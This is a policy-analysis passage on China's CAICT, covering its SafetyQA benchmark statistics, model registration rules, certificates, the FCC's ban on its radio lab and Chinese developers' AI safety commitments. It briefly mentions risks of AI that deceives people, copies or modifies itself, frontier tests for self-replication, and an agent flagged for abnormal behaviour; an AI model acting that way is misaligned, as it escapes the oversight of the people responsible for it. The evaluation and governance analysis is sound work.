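CAICT may run severe-risk tests without disclosing them. It would have reasonable grounds for secrecy, since a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build one. But other Chinese institutions have published in this area. SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai AI Lab, includes questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT could at least announce that such tests exist, as it does for hallucination and coding. Unless the "frontier" part of version 2.0 proves substantial, a foreign evaluator who wants to exchange findings on severe risks will find more published work at the Shanghai lab.

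### Chinese SafetyQA

The academic paper *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest view of CAICT's methods. It describes a set of 2,000 short questions about safety-related knowledge. Most of the team work at Alibaba, but two come from CAICT and one from Nanjing University. Alibaba may have done most of the work, so the paper is only a rough guide to what CAICT does on its own.

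Chinese SafetyQA tests what a model knows, rather than whether it refuses harmful requests, as a typical safety test does. Its questions are harmless, and each has one correct answer that should not change over time. The largest categories are safety theory (29.5 percent of the questions), which includes subjects such as network security; legal and regulatory compliance (27.5 percent); and prejudice and discrimination (22.6 percent). The researchers left out political and ideological questions to avoid controversy, so the most openly documented test with CAICT's name on it omits a subject that is central to the AI Safety Benchmark.

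To build the set, the team collected source material, had language models turn it into questions and answers, and checked the answers using other models and search results. They removed questions that broke their safety rules or were too easy. Two human experts then checked each remaining item, and a third party did a further check.

The researchers then put the questions to 38 models, 13 of them foreign, and published each model's score by name. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers checked by hand that its marking was consistent. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so in effect it marked its own answers. This is less of a problem with short factual answers than it would be with essays, but a second judge would have been better.

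OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 72.87 percent correct, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-Max with 63.15 percent and ByteDance's Doubao-pro with 62.75 percent. Only these three reached the paper's pass mark of 60, which applies to a combined score almost identical to the percentage correct. The foreign models mostly did worse on Chinese law. GPT-4o scored 52.55 to Qwen-Max's 62.91 there, but led on safety theory by 62.03 to 56.27.

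Several of the other findings would be useful to a developer anywhere:

- Models were overconfident. They gave high confidence ratings to wrong answers as well as right ones.
- The same questions were much easier in multiple-choice form, which suggests that models often hold knowledge they fail to produce unprompted.
- Asking a model to reconsider its answer improved accuracy by less than 5 percent and made OpenAI's o1 models worse.
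- Letting a model look up information helped more, especially the smaller models.

The paper also shows how much a hallucination rate depends on the questions. Qwen-Max got 35.8 percent of these wrong, and most models did worse. The error rates were high because the researchers had removed the easy questions, not because the models were less reliable than those in CAICT's other tests.

It is less certain that such knowledge makes a model safe. The researchers tested seven models on risky prompts in Chinese and found that those with higher SafetyQA scores usually gave safer responses. But the sample was small, and more capable models tend to do better at many things, so general capability may explain both results. A model can also correctly identify which chemicals are illegal and still explain how to mix them.

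### Which differences between models mean anything?

Because Chinese SafetyQA has a published sample size, it is possible to work out how much of a gap between two models could be luck. A test uses only some of the questions that the testers could have asked, and a different selection would have produced slightly different scores. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

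where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Qwen-Max, p is 0.6315 and n is 2,000, so the margin is about 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If the researchers had written a much larger set of similar questions, Qwen-Max would probably have scored somewhere between 61.0 and 65.3 percent.

The margin of error on the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of the squares of their individual margins, or about three points here.

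| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin on the gap | Likely to be real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and Qwen-Max | 9.7 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Qwen-Max and GPT-4o | 3.8 | 3.0 | Probably |
| GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus | 1.7 | 3.1 | Can't tell |
| Qwen-Max and Doubao-pro | 0.4 | 3.0 | Can't tell |

These margins are slightly too wide. Every model answered the same questions, so a hard selection would have lowered all their scores, and someone with the question-by-question results could calculate narrower margins. But the formula also ignores mistakes by the judge. It is still good enough to show that the order of second and third place is uncertain, and that GPT-4o, with 59.35 percent correct, did not clearly fail.

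Scores in the smaller categories are much less reliable. Only 32 questions, or 1.6 percent, concern insults and hate. Doubao-pro scored 75 percent on these and GPT-4o scored 62.5 percent, a difference of four questions. The margin of error on Doubao-pro's score alone is 15 points, so this difference is not a sound basis for choosing a model.

The same calculation is impossible for CAICT's hallucination results because its reports give the rates but not the number of questions. Suppose a model hallucinated in 10 percent of 1,000 answers. The margin of error would be 1.9 points, and a model at 15 percent would be clearly worse. If CAICT had used only 100 questions, the margin would be 5.9 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A company choosing between two models therefore can't tell whether such a gap reflects a real difference.

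Sample size is less of a worry in the coding test, where the margin of error would be under one percentage point if each model faced all 15,000 items. But many items are probably variations on the same few pieces of code, with a different attack or programming language, so they provide less independent evidence than 15,000 unrelated items would. If CAICT covered all 1,638 combinations of the nine languages, 14 tasks and 13 attacks, each combination would have only about nine items. Readers would also want to know how close each model came to the next risk level, because a model just above the line for high risk may be no worse than one just below it.

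For comparison, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a 21-page assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 this year. It names the models it compares, gives 95 percent confidence intervals and explains its methods in an appendix. CAISI has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but its assessment gives sceptical readers details they can check. CAICT could provide nearly as much detail without naming any companies by publishing the number of questions, the margin of error and a few sample items for each test.

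## What is a CAICT test or certificate worth, in China and abroad?

A company needs a registration number from CAC, the internet regulator, to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. CAC officials arrange their own tests, and the company does not need a CAICT certificate. Abroad, the clearest official judgement on CAICT as a tester came from the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, which rejected CAICT's radio laboratory over state ownership. A CAICT result for an AI model therefore matters mainly when a customer, an official or another evaluator chooses to rely on it.

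### What a company must do before launch

CAC and six other agencies issued China's main rules for chatbots and image generators, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with CAC. On 31 July, a leading app store had already removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services and told their developers that they lacked the necessary licences, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023).

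Two procedures run side by side. The older algorithm filing is mostly a formality, while the newer registration for large models involves official tests before launch, writes Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A guide from Guangzhou's city government sets out the steps for large models:

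1. The company notifies the provincial office of CAC and collects a form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company corrects the documents or the model and applies again.
4. The national CAC reviews the documents again, makes its own technical assessment and issues a number.

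The company submits its assessment report, user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions, among other things. It also provides two test accounts, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off, so officials can see how much of the good behaviour comes from the model itself.

Scholars disagree about whether registration with CAC amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots, because officials get access before launch and can keep a model offline through several rounds of changes. CAC had registered 190 models by August 2024. It does not publish failures, and one lawyer told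 Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again.

Companies that build on a model already registered with CAC follow a shorter procedure and do not have to submit an assessment report. A foreign retailer could use this procedure for a shopping assistant built on a registered Chinese model, but not for one built on an unregistered American model, even if that model had a CAICT certificate.

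### The tests behind registration

The detailed requirements come from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. It published them first as a technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard that followed, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. (SAMR is China's market regulator, and SAC is its standards administration.)

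Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The 2024 document set these minimum tests:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
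|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

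The 2025 standard keeps the first three pass marks. A model that refuses every sensitive question would fail the last test, because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes.

A model can give 100 risky answers to 1,000 questions and still meet the pass mark for answers. A model slightly below that mark can also pass by chance. If 89 percent of its answers would be acceptable over a very large number of questions, it would pass a single 1,000-question test about one time in six. The company also compiles the question bank itself, so much depends on the officials' own tests.

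The requirements barely cover severe risks. In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. The 2025 standard omits the chapter containing that advice.

Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University pointed out that the 2024 requirements were not binding and that their effect depended on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used them. The 2025 standard is only recommended, and its translators at Georgetown's CSET doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard. Companies still have a reason to take the requirements seriously, because regulators can withhold a registration number.

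### Where a CAICT result fits in

Under the 2024 document, a company could carry out the safety assessment itself or hire an outside agency. CAICT could be that agency, and its findings would go into the company's file as evidence, but they would not replace the official tests. The documents Guangzhou asks for do not include a laboratory certificate.

A score on CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark would not substitute well for the required assessment. TC260 calls for a pass or fail result on each requirement and question banks that cover all 31 risks. CAICT built its benchmark to compare models, and some rounds have covered a single subject, such as hallucination.

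The benchmark could still be useful practice, since it covers much of the same forbidden content. A developer can fix any weakness it reveals before provincial officials find it, and may avoid a round of resubmission. That could be worth more to a start-up waiting to launch than the certificate.

CAICT may also test models for the regulator, CAC. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that CAC had outsourced its model tests to third-party agencies, but nobody named the agencies. CAICT has suitable staff and a large question bank, but it belongs to a different ministry. Neither version of the TC260 requirements lists it among the drafting organisations, although both lists are long and include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The alliance has at least an indirect link to the drafting, because Bao Chenfu of Baidu, a deputy head of the expert panel of the alliance's safety committee, is a named drafter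 of both versions.

Certificates probably matter more for products that the public never uses. A bank buying an AI system for its own staff may have no CAC number to check, so it has more reason to look for another sign of quality. But it isn't always clear which products need registration, and some people in the industry say officials have asked for it even for products meant only for business customers.

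### What a "Trusted AI" certificate tells a buyer

CAICT uses the label "Trusted AI" for a set of assessments of AI products. It published a white paper on trusted AI in 2021, and its 2025 governance report cites that paper as one of the report's foundations. The assessments can cover models or whole products, such as a platform that companies use to develop their own models.

A certificate is more useful to a buyer when the assessment fails more of the unsafe products, but certificates from a lenient assessment and a strict one could look identical on a supplier's website. Suppose there are 100 coding assistants, of which 80 are safe enough for a bank and 20 are not. A lenient assessment passes 78 of the safe ones and 18 of the unsafe ones. Of the 96 certified products, 81 percent are safe, hardly better than the 80 percent the bank would get by choosing at random. A strict assessment passes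 the same 78 safe products but only 4 unsafe ones, so 95 percent of the products it certifies are safe.

In its July 2025 coding test, CAICT rated 13 of the 15 models below high risk, but only 4 at low risk or better. If it issued certificates based on this test, the number of models that passed would depend on which level it required. A buyer who sees a certificate needs to know what level it represents, who paid for the assessment and how many applicants failed.

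Buyers can also make a certificate valuable for reasons that have little to do with safety. If a city government requires one for bidding, every supplier needs it, even if the test is easy and experienced engineers think little of it. A foreign supplier with the certificate could then bid for the contract. If no customer asks for it, the supplier can still mention it in its marketing and may get some useful criticism from the testers.

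A CAICT test or certificate currently seems to be of little benefit to foreign AI developers. A good score on Fangsheng, CAICT's capability-testing platform, might impress a Chinese customer, but it would not help the developer register a service offered to the public.

### CAICT writes the rules, marks the exam and hosts the candidates

CAICT writes specifications, runs tests and hosts the alliance, which creates conflicts of interest. It might write a specification that creates demand for its own tests, or test a large member leniently because it needs that member's support. Members who help draft a specification might also steer it towards things their products already do well.

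CAICT sometimes works closely with companies before testing them. In December 2023, its cloud computing and big data institute and SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, published a joint report on the trustworthiness of large models, for which they share the copyright. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu were the main contributors. CAICT staff also worked with a team mostly from Alibaba on the Chinese SafetyQA test, in which an Alibaba model came second.

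This closeness has benefits, because developers know where their models fail, and a specification written without them might be useless. There is also no good evidence that CAICT has rigged a result for a partner, and the coding test suggests otherwise. Nine of the 15 models tested were Alibaba's, and only four of the 15 were rated below medium risk, so at least five Alibaba models were rated medium or high. CAICT published those totals, though it protected the company by not naming the models.

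Defenders of CAICT can also fairly reply that such combinations are common elsewhere. The British Standards Institution publishes Britain's national standards and sells certification against many of them. In the United States, one UL organisation writes safety standards and another, a company, tests products against them. Industry groups such as the Bluetooth Special Interest Group write a specification and then run the programme that qualifies their own members' products. Expertise is scarce, and the people who wrote a specification often understand it best.

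UL, like CAICT, both writes standards and tests against them, but UL's testing has stronger safeguards. A manufacturer who distrusts UL's testers can often have a rival laboratory test to the same standard, and a different result would embarrass UL. Accreditation, which CAICT's telecoms laboratory had, adds another outside check. For CAICT's AI safety tests, a better safeguard would be publishing enough detail for a second laboratory to repeat them, which CAICT does not do yet.

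CAICT may face competition from another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. The centre has been recruiting companies and experts to build its own AI safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre argued that current frameworks do not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Unlike CAICT, it helped draft the 2025 standard. Two state institutes under one ministry are not fully independent of each other, but if their results for the same model differed, outsiders would learn something about both tests.

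### Why the FCC rejected CAICT's radio laboratory

In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against what it called "bad labs", and they took effect that September. The FCC must withdraw recognition from any laboratory under the ownership, control or direction of a "prohibited entity", a category that includes countries the US Department of Commerce has designated as foreign adversaries. China is one. A laboratory falls under the rule if the prohibited entity meets any one of these conditions:

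1. It holds, directly or indirectly, at least 10 percent of the laboratory's equity, votes or stock.
2. It has the power to decide important matters for the laboratory, even if it never uses that power.
3. It gives the laboratory orders, supervises it or provides most of its funding, or the laboratory is part of its government hierarchy.

On 8 September 2025 the FCC opened cases against seven laboratories (FCC 2025), including CTTL, CAICT's radio laboratory. CAICT had held a separate recognition in its own name, which had expired earlier that year without a request for renewal.

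#### The evidence and the defence

The FCC's case was easy to prove because CAICT's own website places CTTL within CAICT and CAICT under MIIT, and CTTL's test reports listed CAICT's web address as the laboratory's own. The FCC also noted that the laboratory's work had supported certifications for Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment the US government has since listed as a security risk, but it did not accuse the laboratory of doing that work improperly.

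CTTL then confirmed its state ownership in its first reply, according to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2025). It did so again on 27 November. The final order appears to attribute to CTTL a statement about joint founders in Chongqing that came from another laboratory's filing. The error made no difference, because CTTL had itself confirmed the ownership twice.

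CTTL argued that it should not be judged by its ownership. It pointed to the lack of evidence against its work and called the action political and "discriminatory and stigmatizing". It worked under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and said its tests had never led to a breach of client trust or an information security incident. It also warned that removing Chinese state-owned laboratories would harm the global equipment trade and American consumers.

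The FCC replied, without trying to refute most of this, that CTTL had admitted the decisive fact and that the rest was an argument against the rule, which the commission had already settled in May 2025. When it withdrew recognition in February 2026, it refused only measurements made after that. This fits a decision about who should do the testing better than one about bad data.

#### How automatic the ownership test is

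In November 2026, the FCC withdrew recognition from another Chinese laboratory because a Chinese state-owned company held 15 percent of it, above the FCC's 10 percent threshold. The Swiss testing company SGS held the other 85 percent through its Hong Kong subsidiary. The FCC made its decision despite the argument that SGS appointed seven of the laboratory's ten directors and chose its general manager (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*).

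The FCC also pursues laboratories for bad work. In June 2026 it began proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan that admitted copying data from one report to another. Officials found 33 product identifiers that had apparently relied on identical reports, some for different products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026). The FCC did not accuse CTTL of anything similar.

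Technology trade groups argued that a broader ban would needlessly shrink the world's testing capacity. *FCC's Ban on Chinese Testing Labs Marks Shift*, an opinion article in Yicai Global, called the FCC's plans industrial suppression in the language of national security. But the policy has support from both American parties, so a change of president might do little for CTTL. Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democrat, first proposed the ownership ban when she chaired the FCC (Neenan, 2025, *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification*).

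The FCC went further on 29 October 2026, voting to exclude all laboratories in mainland China from December 2028, whoever owns them. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said China did 82 percent of the testing of electronics for the American market in 2025, against about 4 percent for laboratories in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). The new rule excludes laboratories in places that have no mutual recognition agreement or reciprocal trade agreement with the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026) lists Hong Kong among the places that still qualify. Opening a branch there would not help CTTL, because the ownership rule would still apply.

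### Would American officials accept CAICT's AI results?

The FCC case concerned radio equipment and does not bind American agencies that deal with AI. The FCC did not examine CAICT's AI tests, so its decision is not evidence for or against the accuracy of the hallucination rates or coding scores from those tests.

The FCC's ownership test for equipment laboratories shows how an official request for acceptance might go. If an American agency applied the same test to AI evaluators, CAICT would fail on facts that its own laboratory has admitted. Better statistics, more transparent methods or an accreditation certificate would not help. Other agencies may well copy the approach. The law firm Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had also singled out laboratories under the control of foreign adversaries for extra scrutiny.

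One of Carr's reasons also applies to AI. He objected that testing laboratories see confidential information about products, often months before launch. An evaluator with access to an unreleased AI model could learn at least as much, and American officials would probably worry more about the model than about a phone.

A mutual recognition agreement between China and the United States could satisfy the FCC's location rule, but it would leave the ownership rule in place. Any future arrangement for AI tests could face the same two obstacles, and CAICT can't remove the ownership obstacle without ceasing to be a state institute.

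CAICT's results are much easier to use informally. Steptoe points out that the October 2026 rules still let manufacturers use Chinese laboratories for research and early checks, as long as they don't rely on the results in an application for certification. An American AI evaluator could treat CAICT's work similarly. If CAICT reported that a particular way of disguising malicious requests worked on many coding models, the evaluator could try the method on its own systems and rely on its own result. It would need enough detail to repeat the test, but it would not need to formally recognize CAICT.

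The FCC's order does not bind other governments, including Canada's. In test reports filed with the FCC, CTTL said it was also accredited by ISED, the Canadian department that regulates radio equipment.

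## What have Chinese developers promised through the alliance, and does anyone check?

CAICT has also collected safety promises from the companies whose models it tests. Seventeen Chinese companies signed six commitments through the alliance in December 2024, and five more had joined them by January 2026. The commitments resemble those developers from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024, but they leave out Seoul's central promise to hold back a model if its risks stayed too high. In July 2025, 18 companies described what they had done to meet the commitments. There is no sign that anyone checked those descriptions, and a company that breaks a commitment faces no stated penalty.

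### The six commitments

China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is about a page long. A company that signs it promises the following:

1. **Staff and risk management.** It puts someone in charge of AI safety and security, sets up specialist teams, and manages risks from development through to use. It sets its own "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" precautions when it releases a model openly.
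2. **Testing.** Its experts red-team each model, which means attacking it to find weaknesses, before every release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
3. **Data.** It looks for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading or harmful material in the training data. It also encrypts business data and keeps its models from revealing trade secrets or users' private information.
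4. **Infrastructure.** It monitors the hardware and software that its AI systems run on, has people try to break in, and prepares for emergencies.
5. **Transparency.** It publishes its safety measures and tells the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they may carry.
6. **Research.** It studies the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and shares its findings.

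Much of this is good practice for any large software company. A hospital buying an AI system would want its supplier to do all of it. The third and fourth commitments are also fairly specific about how to carry them out.

The commitments are much weaker on what a company should do when it finds a problem. Under the second commitment, for example, a company must test a model before release but need not delay the release if the test goes badly. None of the six mentions biological or chemical weapons.

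Some accounts overstate the commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the signatories as promising continuous testing that includes "alignment checks", which would assess whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Those words do not appear in the English text of the commitments.

### The 17 signatories

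The companies signed under their legal names, and literal translation makes some of them hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Under their familiar names, the first signatories were:

- **Large technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei and Tencent
- **Developers of large models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
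- **Older AI companies:** 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **Telecoms operators:** China Mobile, and China Telecom through its AI subsidiary
- **Security:** 360

The original signatories include most of the companies that a foreign safety researcher would want to reach, but not Moonshot AI. A month after the commitments were signed, Moonshot had a reasoning model competitive with OpenAI's o1. It may be one of the five companies that signed later, but CAICT's January 2026 governance report does not name them.

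Volcano Engine, the ByteDance subsidiary that signed, sells AI services to businesses. The text does not specify whether the promises also cover the chatbots and video apps that other parts of ByteDance run.

### How the commitments compare with Seoul's

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments with 16 companies, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In the Carnegie Endowment article *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) says the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but Zhipu was the only one to sign at the summit. He does not say which others they approached or what reasons those companies gave, but he thinks their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

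Seoul's list has since grown to 20 and now includes MiniMax and 01.AI. Those two and Zhipu have therefore signed both sets of commitments, which differ as follows:

| Subject | 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Before each release or update | Yes, for severe threats |
| Organisation | A named leader and specialist teams | Internal structures for safety |
| Public information | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Abilities and limits, plus a published safety framework |
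| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" precautions | No specific promise |
| Training and customer data | Detailed promises | No specific promise |
| Infrastructure | Break-in tests and emergency plans | Cybersecurity, mainly to protect unreleased model weights |
| Risk thresholds | None, only baselines that each company sets | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable |
| If a risk stays above the threshold | Nothing | The company does not develop or deploy the model |

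The last two rows matter most. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer should already have decided how much help of this kind is intolerable, and it has promised not to release the model if it can't bring the risk below that level. Under the 2024 Commitments, it could run its tests, follow its own risk procedure, add a filter and release the model without clearly breaking a commitment.

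The "risk baselines" in the first commitment are the nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold. But a company does not have to publish its baseline, set it with severe risks in mind, or do anything in particular when a model falls short of it.

Singer suggests that China left out such red lines because they would have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy. That is plausible, though the companies may also have objected. Still, in its governance report, CAICT advises developers to decide which frontier risks they will accept. It gives no Chinese example of this, only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

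The promises made in Seoul are stronger on paper, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, have not published the safety framework they promised.

Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it, either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but the rating relies on the company's own survey answers. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. Companies can also weaken their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

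Still, outsiders can read these companies' frameworks and notice when they change, which is how people know about Anthropic's retreat. A Chinese company could lower an unpublished risk baseline without anyone outside the company finding out.

### Did the Chinese drafters copy Seoul?

Singer argues that the similar promises and sometimes identical wording give good reason to believe the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The timing fits, since the alliance published its commitments seven months after the Seoul summit. Zhipu signed both sets, and other Chinese companies knew about the Seoul commitments because the organisers had contacted them.

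But the shared language may come from an older source, the voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to red-team their models, to report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and to use AI to help with society's greatest challenges. Some form of all three promises appears in both the Seoul and Chinese texts, so the drafters at CAICT could have taken them from either the White House text or the Seoul one.

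The alliance already had a self-discipline pledge in 2019, so its idea of voluntary promises did not have to come from Seoul. If the drafters did work from the Seoul text, they left out its most distinctive part.

The Seoul Commitments were probably one model for the alliance's commitments, but neither CAICT nor the alliance has documented how they wrote the text. Calling it "China's version of the Seoul Commitments" would mislead readers into expecting thresholds, which it does not include.

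### What changed in July 2025

A longer text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, who is also the alliance's secretary-general, presented it alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and another research institute under MIIT. The foreign audience included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson.

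The first five commitments are almost the same as in 2024. In the sixth, companies now also promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues say this may allude to preventing catastrophic misuse. They are right to be cautious, because the text defines neither term. A company could fulfil the promise by studying AI-assisted bioweapons or fraud with cloned voices.

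According to AI Frontiers, the new text puts slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. That is true of misuse, but the drafters removed the 2024 promise to examine agents and robots for "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the companies had come to a promise about loss of control.

Despite the removal, the alliance still pays some attention to such problems. In March 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, the alliance advised organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut it down. But this was advice to users about one product, whereas the deleted words had committed developers to research.

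The drafters also changed what companies promise to publish. In the 2024 version, the promise to share findings comes right after the promise to assess risks. In the 2025 version, it is attached to research on beneficial AI, and the sentence on misuse contains no promise to publish.

This matters for companies that test for severe risks in private. DeepSeek has internally tested its models for frontier risks, according to an unnamed source in South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025). The tests reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattack capabilities, and DeepSeek has not published the results. A strict reader of the 2024 text could argue that it should have published them, but that argument would be much weaker under the 2025 text.

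### What Commitment VII would require

The Framework also has a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. A company promises to take an active part in global dialogues on AI safety, security and governance, and to share its experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The rest concerns public education and training.

A Chinese developer that has accepted this commitment has not promised to answer foreign evaluators, provide a model for testing, share test results or report dangerous incidents. It could refuse a British evaluator's request and still meet the commitment by speaking at a conference in Geneva.

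The commitment is more useful to an evaluator whose request closely matches its wording. A proposal to compare methods of assessing risk fits almost exactly, and the developer's staff could cite the commitment when asking their managers for permission. Nothing in the commitment supports a request to inspect an unreleased model.

The English version of the Framework is also more international in tone than the Chinese. The English preamble describes self-discipline as a foundation for gaining the trust of the "international community", while the Chinese one refers to "social trust" (*shehui xinren*). The seventh commitment has much the same meaning in both languages.

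### Who signed the 2025 text?

Sources disagree about whether any companies signed the Framework. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round. One reader objected that the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so nobody had signed it yet. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that five companies that did not sign in 2024 had signed the updated text.

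CAICT's own publications suggest that each account is partly wrong. The announcement of the Framework includes the full text but no list of companies, and it says that CnAISDA's members launched the Framework. CAICT's governance report says that 22 companies have signed the December 2024 commitments. That is five more than the original 17, so the five companies that Zhang and colleagues mention probably signed those commitments later. CAICT gives no number of signatories for the Framework.

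DeepSeek's supposed absence is open to question because there is no public list for it to be missing from. The Framework sets out seven promises in full, so it is more than a work plan. The plan for future work is a short passage in CAICT's announcement.

CAICT may regard the two texts as versions of a single pledge, so that companies that signed the first also count as signatories of the second. In its announcement, CAICT says it will work with the "signing companies" to put the Framework into practice, which would make sense if the 2024 signatories were already covered. However, a company that signed six promises in 2024 has not clearly agreed to a seventh. Anyone who wants to rely on Commitment VII should first ask the company whether it accepts it.

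### What companies reported

Also in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under the six original commitments. CAICT's governance report says a website for the disclosures presents 43 "typical practices", including the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

The report does not name the 18 companies. If only signatories could take part, the 18 included at least 13 of the 17 companies that signed in December 2024 and at least one of the five that joined later. That is a high response rate for a voluntary exercise, though as many as four of the original signatories may not have reported.

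The disclosures look thin. Eighteen companies made six commitments each, so one practice per commitment would take 108 entries. The website shows 43, about 40 percent of that. One entry might cover several commitments, and CAICT may have published only some of what companies reported. Even so, the published entries average between two and three per company, for commitments that range from encryption to robots.

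Companies also chose what to describe, and CAICT does not claim to have verified any of it. It writes that sandbox tests (trials in a controlled setting) and work with third parties could in future ensure that disclosures are true. Its earlier announcement of the Framework listed "test verification" as a next step. CAICT's own safety tests could check part of the second commitment, but most of the published results are anonymous.

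A company's report could also be true but misleading. CAICT notes that large companies usually assign AI safety to one department, which struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and IT staff across the group. Such a company could truthfully report that it has a safety team, but an outsider would also need to know whether that team can delay a product.

#### One company against one commitment

The governance report describes the work of iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, in enough detail to compare it with the fourth commitment, on infrastructure. CAICT does not say whether the details came from iFlytek's July disclosure, so the comparison is only an example of how a check might work.

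According to CAICT, iFlytek reviews the code of its model-training platform, the interfaces customers use to access its models, and the web pages staff use to manage the system. It also runs penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break in. They look for ways to use the system without permission and for flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database.

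| What Commitment IV includes | What CAICT reports about iFlytek |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and protecting hardware and software | Code reviews, but nothing on monitoring or hardware |
| Regular penetration tests | Tests of several systems, with no word on how often |
| Finding and reporting weaknesses | The kinds of flaw it looks for, but not how many it found or who hears about them |
| Assessing the resulting risks | Nothing |
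| An emergency plan, with clear responsibilities and later improvements | Nothing |

The description is credible because it names the systems and the types of flaw. It is fairly good evidence that iFlytek kept its promise to run penetration tests, but it doesn't show whether the company met much of the rest of the commitment. iFlytek may well have an excellent emergency plan, but a reader would have to take that on trust.

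An independent auditor could check iFlytek's commitment without revealing the company's weaknesses to attackers. The auditor could inspect the dates of the last few tests, choose some serious flaws and confirm that engineers fixed them, then publish a short statement saying whether the company had met the commitment. No such statement seems to exist for any signatory.

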